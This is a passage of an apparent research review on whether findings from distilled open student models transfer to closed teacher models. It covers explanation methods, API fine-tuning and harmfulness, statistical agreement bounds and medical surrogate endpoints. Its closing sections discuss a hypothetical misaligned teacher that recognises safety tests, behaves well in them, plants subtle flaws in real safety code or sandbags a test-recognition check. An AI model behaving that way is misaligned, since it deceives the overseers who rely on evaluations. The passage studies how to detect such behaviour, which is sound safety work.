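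Measurements from inside the open models were a worse guide. Attention weights, which record how much a model draws on each part of a text, were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another model's deletion effects. Two models can give a sentence equal attention even when it pushes their answers in opposite directions. A researcher who finds that a student's attention resembles that of other open models therefore learns little about what drives the teacher's answers.

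### When an open model explained GPT-4o

These averages combine prompts with very different results. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o relied most on the same sentence of a passage. They sorted the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence, which they call support. The two models shared a most influential sentence 82% of the time in the top third and 47% of the time in the other two thirds. In the top third, a sentence picked at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time.

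The same split appeared for the other five closed or hosted models and with Llama-3.1-8B as the surrogate. Support is useful to anyone studying a proxy because it requires no calls to the teacher. The surrogate's confidence did not work as a substitute for support. Qwen matched GPT-4o and the other targets slightly less often on the one-third of questions where it was most confident (a median of 57%, against 61% on the rest).

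Surrogate explanations were most reliable when the answer was "true", since a single sentence of the passage usually states it. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot locate. A student can help explain a teacher's error only if it makes the same error. When a target answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even among questions with high support, compared with 66% to 80% when both gave the same wrong answer.

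None of these pairs was a student and its teacher. To find out whether distillation improves the match, researchers would have to measure deletion effects in the starting model, the student and the teacher.

The closed models' APIs returned only the 19 most probable tokens, so when a model assigned nearly all the probability to "true", the probability of "false" could be missing. Leaving those cases out gave the median of 0.404 for deletions, while filling them in with an extreme value lowered it to 0.165. Leaving them out is the sounder choice, but it removes the questions on which the closed model gives its answer the highest probability.

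If an API returns no probabilities, estimating them by sampling is expensive. For 100 questions with ten sentences each, taking 20 samples of the original and of each version with one sentence deleted would require 22,000 calls. A cheaper, narrower test is to delete the sentence the student relies on most, separately delete another sentence of similar length, and count how often each deletion changes the teacher's answer. With one sample per version, 150 questions take 450 calls. Random sampling alone will change some answers, but it affects both deletions about equally.

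### Borrowing explanations from a cheaper model

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, used cheap models to explain expensive ones. They used two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both remove random parts of an input, here 1,000 times, and record the model's answer each time. The methods then fit a simple formula that predicts the answer from the parts that remain, and its weights show which parts matter. Explaining GPT-4o on 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100.

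The team instead fitted the formula to a cheap model's answers and measured how often the formula predicted GPT-4o's answers to the altered inputs. The table shows LIME results for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

| Model used for the explanation | Accuracy on its own answers | Accuracy on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 98.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.2% | 80.9% |
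| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.3% | 81.1% |

Beyond a certain size, larger models were no better as proxies. The 7B Qwen model did as well as the 72B one, and the small Llama model beat the large one. The first row shows the risk of judging an explanation on the model that produced it. The smallest model's explanations were nearly perfect for its own answers, perhaps because it gave almost the same answer every time, but they were useless for GPT-4o's answers.

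These percentages look much better than the r² values for deletions, but they measure performance on an easier task. Removing a few words rarely changes which of the two answers GPT-4o gives, so a formula can be highly accurate even if it weights the words very differently from GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues therefore screen a proxy before using it. They take up to 50 inputs on which the proxy and the target agree, and check that the proxy's explanations predict the target's answers at least 90% as accurately as the target's own explanations do. For each new input, they then use the proxy's explanation only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise, they pay for an explanation from the target. On average, 98.9% of the proxies that passed the first check should have passed. The check also rejected some good proxies, which matters less when several cheap candidates are available.

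They also tested whether the explanations were useful for changing GPT-4o's behaviour. They added misleading examples to its prompts until its accuracy on the sentiment task fell below 80%, then removed the examples that the explanations identified as harmful. Accuracy recovered to 94.0% with a proxy's explanations, 94.2% with GPT-4o's own and 87.1% when they removed examples at random. This is stronger evidence for anyone with API access, because the team acted on the explanations and measured the result on the target itself, but it still concerns only the effect of inputs. The team expects proxies to do worse on complex reasoning. For future work, it suggests fine-tuning them to match the target, which would make them distilled proxies.

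### Fine-tuning the teacher through an API

Researchers can test findings about training more directly if a company lets customers fine-tune the teacher. They upload the data they used on the student and see whether the teacher changes in the same way. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, as the first section described, so this test is now mainly useful for understanding earlier results.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of ordinary training data on open and closed models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two sets of everyday instructions with answers, using 14,624 examples from each and no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five random seeds. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that a model fulfilled.

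Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of open model and data set, though by varying amounts. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model's score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. But when the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same data, its score fell below the original model's. The five copies trained on Alpaca were safer on average, although their scores varied widely. Someone who had studied only the two open models would have expected the closed model's harmfulness to rise as well.

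The reversal does not establish that GPT-4o-mini's weights respond differently to this data, because the service may have changed more than the weights:

- OpenAI did not disclose the training method. The team had used low-rank adaptation on the open models, with batches of 64 examples, while the service allowed at most 32.
- The training log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available. The team suspects that OpenAI added safeguards during training or when the model answered requests.
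- Only the last three checkpoints were available, so an early rise in harmfulness would have gone unseen.
- OpenAI flagged the account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the benchmark's own questions, and the team left out ten of them for the rest of the experiment.

Companies may also screen the uploaded data and reject the examples that matter most to the finding. It is also unclear which versions of the open models the paper used. It describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning, which would have had fewer safety behaviors to lose.

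Earlier work cited by Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful, so even two closed models from one company changed in opposite directions after fine-tuning. The average score also did not reflect one change for the worse. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini refused more often, but some of their answers contained threats and insults that the team never saw from the original model.

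A control from the same study could separate some of these causes. The team fine-tuned the Llama model on its *own* answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, and harmfulness rose far less than with the human-written answers, so the new content was mostly responsible, rather than the process of fine-tuning. Researchers can run the same control on a closed teacher. If its harmfulness were 20% before fine-tuning, 12% after training on its own answers and 15% after training on Dolly, then Dolly would appear to have made the teacher 5 points safer than the original, but 3 points more harmful than the copy that went through the same service. The comparison fails if the company's safeguards respond to the data, for instance by adding more safety training for Dolly than for the teacher's own answers.

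If the teacher can't be fine-tuned, researchers can repeat the training on several students with different starting models, which at least shows whether the effect depends on a particular starting model. Agreement among open models is weak evidence about a closed one, since Fraser and colleagues' two open models moved in the same direction. Putting the training examples in the teacher's prompt is a different intervention from fine-tuning because it leaves the weights unchanged.

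### What stays out of reach without weights

Besides version changes and withheld information, Michaelov and colleagues describe a credit assignment problem. Nobody outside the company can tell which part of a closed system produced a behaviour, which is especially serious for claims about mechanism. Suppose a separate filter blocks certain medical questions before they reach the teacher. A student trained on the resulting refusals must learn to refuse in its own weights. Researchers could then describe the student's refusal mechanism correctly and in detail, even if the teacher's weights contained no such mechanism.

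When an API withholds probabilities, researchers also can't answer some questions that sound purely behavioural. In one example, a camper who forgot her pillow stuffs an old sweater with something to replace it. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, researchers compare its probability for "leaves", which is unlikely but possible, with its probability for "water", which wouldn't work. If the model writes "clothes", researchers learn neither probability. Asking it which of the two words is more sensible tests its ability to answer questions about language, which may favour larger, more heavily fine-tuned models.

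The framework rates open-weight models as only "sometimes" sufficient for research on mechanisms, because some questions also require the training data or code. The table applies the framework to questions that a study of a proxy might raise about the teacher.

| Question about the teacher | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Which sentence in a prompt affects the answer most? | Token probabilities or many samples |
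| Which of two unlikely continuations does it find more probable? | Probabilities for tokens the user chooses |
| Which components produce a behaviour? | Weights |
| When during training did the behaviour appear? | Checkpoints |
| Which training examples caused it? | Training data, often with checkpoints and gradients (the updates each example would cause) |
| Would the same training produce it again? | Several training runs with different random seeds |

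Researchers who distil their own student have everything in the right-hand column for the distillation stage. They can find out which of the teacher's answers taught the student a behaviour and when in training it appeared. But the teacher learned the behaviour from other data and possibly in another way, so the student's training history can't establish how the teacher learned it.

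## What level of agreement justifies a conclusion about the teacher?

When researchers can't test a finding on the teacher, they have to rely on how closely the student matches the teacher. The level of agreement they need depends on the finding. Agreement of 95% can justify a claim that the teacher refuses roughly 40% of medical questions, but not a claim that it invents a source in 2% of its answers.

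### What an agreement figure guarantees

Suppose the student and teacher answer the same prompts once each, and a judge labels whether each response shows some behaviour. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the student shows it and c the share on which only the teacher does. Prompts on which both models show it add equally to both rates, so

student's rate − teacher's rate = b − c

The models disagree on a share b + c of the prompts, and their two rates differ by b − c. Because neither b nor c can be negative, the rates differ by at most the share of prompts on which the models disagree.

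If the student and teacher agree on 95% of prompts and the student shows a behaviour on 40% of them, the teacher shows it on between 35% and 45%. If the student shows it on 2%, the teacher's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 7%, so the teacher may never show the behaviour or may show it more than three times as often as the student. The models can agree on 95% of prompts without having a single case in common, for example if the student shows the behaviour on 2% of prompts and the teacher on a different 3%.

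When a finding is a change between two conditions, the errors in the two estimated rates can add up. In the invented study from earlier sections, the sentence "I have already told my colleagues this" raises the student's acceptance of false claims from 10% to 25%. If the models agree on 95% of prompts in each condition, the teacher's rate is between 5% and 15% without the sentence and between 20% and 30% with it. The teacher's rise could then be between 5 and 25 points, up to 10 points away from the student's rise of 15. With 90% agreement, the teacher's change could be between −5 and 35 points, so even its direction would be uncertain.

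This bound is loose when the teacher's answers vary between samples. A perfect copy of a teacher with 87% self-agreement would disagree with it on 13% of prompts, even though their true rates are identical. Researchers who have several samples per prompt can instead bound the difference between the overall rates by the root-mean-square gap between the two models' per-prompt rates, described in the section on behavioural agreement.

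Agreement measured on a sample of prompts is also only an estimate. Ten disagreements on 200 prompts give a 95% interval for the disagreement rate of about 2.4% to 9%. If the student's rate on the whole pool is 2%, the teacher's could therefore be as high as 11%.

Anyone who has the teacher's labels can calculate the teacher's rate directly, which is more precise than using the bound. The bound is useful when a publication reports agreement without the labels, or when researchers have measured agreement on a random sample of prompts and then run only the student on many more from the same pool.

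The derivation uses only label counts, so the bound applies only to the prompts tested and, if researchers drew those prompts at random, to the pool they drew from.

The bound also applies only to the behaviour the judge labelled. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) compares a student with a teacher that combines several models' predictions. The student gave 1 broadly misaligned answer in 320 and the teacher gave 2. On medical questions, the student gave 12 bad answers in 320 and the teacher gave 5. That gap could be chance, and according to the paper, differences in model and judge versions may have contributed to it. But the close match on broad misalignment did not show that the two would match on medical answers, since any two models that rarely show a behaviour will have similar rates of it.

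### Agreement across prompts and across findings

Two models can agree on most prompts and still respond differently to a change in the prompt. The table shows two invented pairs of models, each tested on 100 false claims with and without the added sentence.

| Pair | Agreement without the sentence | Agreement with it | Student's rise | Teacher's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the same claims at first | 100% | 85% | 15 points | 0 points |
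| Never accept the same claim | 80% | 50% | 15 points | 15 points |

In the top row, both models accept the same ten claims without the added sentence. Adding it makes the student accept fifteen more and has no effect on the teacher. Average agreement is 92.5%, but the student's finding does not hold for the teacher. In the bottom row, each model accepts ten claims that the other rejects, and the sentence adds fifteen more to each list, again without overlap. Agreement is below chance in both conditions, yet the student's finding holds exactly for the teacher.

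A study of a proxy usually needs agreement across findings, meaning that changes that affect the student also affect the teacher. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. For example, tumour shrinkage is used in place of survival because it is much quicker to measure.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had many skipped beats were at high risk of sudden death, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed skipped beats, expecting to save lives. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) describes the trial that tested this on more than 2,000 survivors. Patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those who took a placebo. The drugs' effect on skipped beats did not predict their effect on deaths.

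In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal conditions for a valid surrogate. His main criterion is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For a distilled proxy, the surrogate is the student's answer, the outcome is the teacher's answer and the treatment is the added sentence. The pair in the top row of the table fails the criterion. The teacher accepts every claim the student accepts when the prompt lacks the sentence, but only 10 of the 25 claims the student accepts when the prompt includes it. Predicting the teacher's answer from the student's therefore also requires knowing which prompt they received.

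The criterion is very strict. Cholesterol would meet it as a surrogate for heart disease only if drugs prevented heart disease solely by lowering cholesterol, and researchers rarely understand the biology well enough to establish that. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

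Many medical statisticians now examine two relationships separately. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the final outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome. Researchers can check trial-level surrogacy only by comparing several trials.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a measure that predicts how patients fare but barely predicts a treatment's effect on how they fare. Some breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery have no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these patients had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events as other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on how many patients had no invasive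 cancer left explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. *Standardizing pCR/MPR Assessment in NSCLC After Neoadjuvant Therapy* describes a similar pattern in lung cancer.

The association can also be similarly strong at both levels. In eight trials of another breast cancer treatment, disease-free survival correlated with overall survival at 0.90 among patients, and the treatment effects on the two outcomes had an R² of 0.85 across trials.

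Some of the explanations Buyse and colleagues give for a split also apply to language models. Patients with less advanced cancer tend to do well on both measures, whatever the treatment does. Similarly, an obscure false claim may fool both student and teacher, so they agree across prompts even if the added sentence affects only the student. A treatment can also affect survival through side effects that the surrogate doesn't measure. Likewise, the added sentence might trigger a trained response or a filter in the teacher that the student lacks.

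The comparison with medicine is limited because a surrogate endpoint may help cause the final outcome, whereas the student's answer never causes the teacher's. Only the statistical part of the theory applies, which concerns whether effects on the student's answers predict effects on the teacher's.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, Schultzberg (2026) applies the theory to companies that test changes to AI products offline before releasing them. He proves that neither level implies the other. Prentice's criterion can hold exactly within every experiment while effects on the offline score don't predict effects on users. This can happen if a higher score goes with better outcomes in one experiment and worse outcomes in the next. The criterion can also fail in every experiment while the two effects are always equal.

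### Building a track record

To measure agreement across findings, researchers have to repeat several of the student's findings on the teacher and count how many hold. If 8 of 10 hold, and the ten are a fair sample of comparable findings, the 95% interval for the chance that the next one holds runs from about 44% to 97%. If the true rate were at the lower end, eight or more of the ten would hold only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, eight or fewer would hold only 2.5% of the time.

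Even if ten out of ten findings from a student are confirmed on the teacher, the 95% confidence interval for the true confirmation rate extends down to 69%. With 80 confirmed out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. No published study appears to have repeated a student's finding on its closed teacher, so researchers who want to know how often such findings hold will have to collect their own data.

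The meaning of a count such as 8 confirmed findings out of 10 depends on the power of the replications and the criterion for confirmation. If all ten findings were true of the teacher and each replication had 80% power, researchers would expect to confirm about eight, so a perfect proxy would typically score 8 out of 10. But if "confirmed" only means that the teacher's effect had the same sign, a useless proxy would be right half the time and would score eight or more in 5.5% of cases.

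Noise also weakens correlations between effect sizes. In Schultzberg's running example, the true R² between the two sets of effects is 0.6, but measurement error in both sets lowers the observed value to 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they know the standard errors.

The findings also have to be of the same kind. Suppose all six findings about tone were confirmed, but only two of the four about refusals were. The chance that the next finding about refusals will be confirmed then has an interval of about 7% to 93%, and the tone findings don't narrow it. Combining different kinds can also create a relationship that exists in none of them. Schultzberg constructs two classes of product change. Within each class, the effects on two measures are unrelated (R² = 0), but one class has higher average effects on both. Pooling the classes gives an R² of 0.81. He therefore recommends defining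 the classes before looking at the results.

A larger effect in the student is a safer guide to the direction of the teacher's effect. Schultzberg calculates how far a change must raise the offline score before the risk that it fails to help users drops to 10%. The required rise is 4.84 points when the true R² is 0.3, 2.94 when it is 0.6, and 1.85 when it is 0.9. At an R² of 0.6, only about a fifth of changes have effects large enough, in either direction, to justify a decision without a live test. These figures assume normally distributed effects and a known relationship between offline and live effects. When he simulated estimating that relationship from 100 past changes, a rule meant to keep the share of bad releases below 5% failed to do so in a fifth of the simulations.

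Precise measurement can't make up for a weak relationship between the things measured. Schultzberg also analysed 183 real experiments with news headlines, in which a language model rated how clearly each headline described its article. The ratings and click rates were fairly precise, but effects on the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks. Under his rule, every headline needed a live test. He deliberately chose a rating that measured something other than appeal, much as a researcher might check a student's tone and then draw conclusions about its refusals.

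A track record can also go out of date. For advanced colorectal cancer, survival without the disease getting worse had a trial-level R² of 0.98 in an analysis of 10 trials but only 0.46 in a later analysis of 22. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the arrival of better follow-up treatments can weaken such relationships. A new version of the teacher could similarly make a proxy's track record out of date.

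Researchers may also stop checking once the student's record looks good. If they test only surprising findings on the teacher and accept the rest, they won't notice if the accepted ones start to fail. Schultzberg proposes auditing a random share of the decisions that would otherwise go untested. A team that would accept 50 student findings without testing them could pick five at random and try to replicate them on the teacher.

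### The evidence each kind of finding needs

The table covers the five kinds of finding from the first section, and adds the claim that the teacher lacks a behaviour.

| Claim about the teacher | Evidence that justifies it | What agreement with the student can add |
|---|---|---|
| It shows X at least once | One clear response that a person has checked and that came from the teacher | Nothing, though the student can suggest prompts |
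| It shows X at a certain rate | Teacher samples on prompts from the relevant pool | A range, which is useful if disagreement is small compared with the rate |
| A change of prompt shifts the rate | The same comparison on the teacher | A range, or a forecast if comparable findings have held |
| A training intervention has an effect | Fine-tuning the teacher, with a control | Weak support, unless training effects have matched in similar pairs of models |
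| A mechanism produces X | The teacher's weights | No proof at any level of agreement |
| It does not show X above a stated rate | Many teacher samples under conditions that should bring X out | An upper limit, which can't be lower than the disagreement |

A student may be a better guide to where a teacher's behaviour occurs than to how often. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that in subliminal learning, the teacher determined which tasks and subjects misaligned behaviour spread to most strongly, while the distillation data controlled how much of it the student inherited. Different data could therefore have changed how often the student showed the behaviour without much changing where.

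For training effects, researchers can apply the same intervention to several open teachers and a student of each, then check whether the effects match. If they usually do, that would support a forecast for a closed teacher that resembles the open ones. Skipping this comparison is risky, since fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness where it raised that of two open models.

A student is little help in showing that the teacher never does X. If the student never does X and agrees with the teacher on 99% of prompts, the teacher does X on at most 1% of those prompts. That limit comes entirely from the teacher's own responses, so the student adds nothing. A rate below the limit can still matter, because a model that answers a million requests a day and misbehaves in 0.1% of them misbehaves a thousand times a day.

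Ordinary chats may never contain a backdoor's trigger, so sampling can at most show that a behavior's rate is below some bound, such as 0.1%, on the kind of prompt sampled.

### Does general agreement matter once a finding has been replicated?

One view is that agreement between the distilled model and the teacher no longer matters once researchers have measured the effect in the teacher. Agreement was only a reason to expect the effect there, and more matching answers to other questions can't make the measurement more accurate.

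The opposite view is that a replication covers only one set of questions and one wording, and can succeed by luck, so agreement gives some further reason to think the result is real and extends beyond what was tested. How much it adds depends on how the replication turned out. Suppose researchers would give a finding a 40% chance of being true of the teacher if general agreement were low, and 70% if it were high. The replication has 80% power, and a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the expected direction if there is no effect.

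| General agreement | Before the replication | After a significant result | After a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 96% | 12% |
| High | 70% | 99% | 32% |

After a successful replication on the teacher, the difference between high and low agreement nearly disappears, but after a non-significant result it remains substantial and can help researchers decide whether to pay for a larger replication. Testing a second wording on the teacher costs a few dollars for short questions and gives better evidence than general agreement, so agreement is mainly useful for the many variations that nobody will test.

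When a finding can't be replicated on the teacher, as with most claims about training, agreement may be the only evidence available. High agreement is still not a substitute for replication, because the 70% and 40% above were assumptions, and only a track record could show the real numbers. Most agreement may also come from general ability or from the starting model. Chlenski and colleagues recommend validating a surrogate at the level of the explanation being made. For a claim that certain training stops a model from abandoning correct answers, the most relevant evidence would be several prompt-based findings about abandoned answers that have held on the teacher. Such evidence would justify expecting a similar training effect in the teacher, but not reporting one as a finding.

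### A teacher that recognises tests

All these methods assume that the teacher behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) consider a teacher that doesn't. They work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and worry that a powerful misaligned model, one with aims its developers don't want, might recognise safety tests and behave well in them.

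They propose distilling such a teacher into a weaker, harmless model. If the misalignment passes to the student, the student may be worse at hiding it, so its behaviour could reveal something about the teacher. If the misalignment doesn't pass, developers may get a harmless model with useful abilities. In the version meant to expose the teacher, the goal is to transfer the misalignment without the ability to conceal it.

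Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests that a student trained to imitate a scheming model might be worse at hiding its scheming, because it may behave like a random draw from many possible schemers, some with poor strategies, rather than like a single consistent one. But the post also accepts that the student might reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly, including its strategy for rare failures, so a student that looks harmless doesn't show that its teacher is harmless.

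Suppose a student plants subtle flaws in 30% of the safety research code it writes, while the teacher plants none in 300 test tasks. By the standards used so far, the finding doesn't hold for the teacher. But a teacher that recognised the tests would also produce 300 clean results, so the teacher might still plant flaws in real work.

Critics can reply that the claim is now close to untestable through the API, because flaws in the teacher's code would confirm it but clean code can't count against it. The student's flaws could also come from distillation itself, which can create faults that the teacher never had, as it did in the students of o1-mini that became easier to jailbreak.

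The claim becomes more testable if its supporters state how reliably the teacher recognises tests. With 300 clean results, the upper limit on the rate of flaws is about 1%. If the teacher would plant flaws in 30% of the tasks it takes for real, it must have recognised at least 29 out of 30 tests. After 3,000 clean results, it must have recognised at least 299 out of 300. Supporters can keep raising the figure, but each increase attributes a more remarkable ability to the teacher, and researchers can test that ability separately by asking it to sort tests from real tasks. (A teacher that is hiding something might also do badly on that test on purpose.)

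Another approach is to vary how realistic the tasks look. If the teacher plants flaws in 4% of the most realistic tasks and in none of the obviously artificial ones, that is direct evidence against it. Finding no flaws in either group would show little, because the teacher might have recognised both as tests. Records of real use would be better evidence, but usually only the company and its customers have them.

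The distillation data may contain evidence too. Redwood Research suggests repeating a distillation with part of the data removed to find out what causes a behaviour. If the student stops planting flaws when researchers remove 200 of the teacher's answers, they can examine those answers. Redwood Research concedes that detecting misalignment through a complicated training method is unlikely, by itself, to convince sceptics. Recognisably harmful examples of the teacher's own work would be much clearer evidence, and a single one would confirm that the behaviour exists. But the answers might look harmless, like the science answers that passed on a disposition in Tang and Yen's experiments.

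Researchers need to know how often the method wrongly finds a hidden behaviour in a teacher that doesn't have it. They can test the method on open teachers with and without a planted hidden behaviour. Suppose the students of 9 in 10 teachers with the behaviour reveal it, and the students of 1 in 10 teachers without it appear to. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a teacher has the behaviour by nine, so a researcher who was 5% confident beforehand should become 32% confident. With only ten teachers of each kind, the true multiplier could be far from nine. A planted behaviour may also pass to students more easily than one that arose during ordinary training.

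Prasanna and colleagues found that students' increased tendency to confess largely disappeared when the student and teacher did not share a pretrained base model. They therefore recommend distilling into the teacher's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. For a closed model, only the developer has that checkpoint, so outside researchers cannot follow this recommendation.
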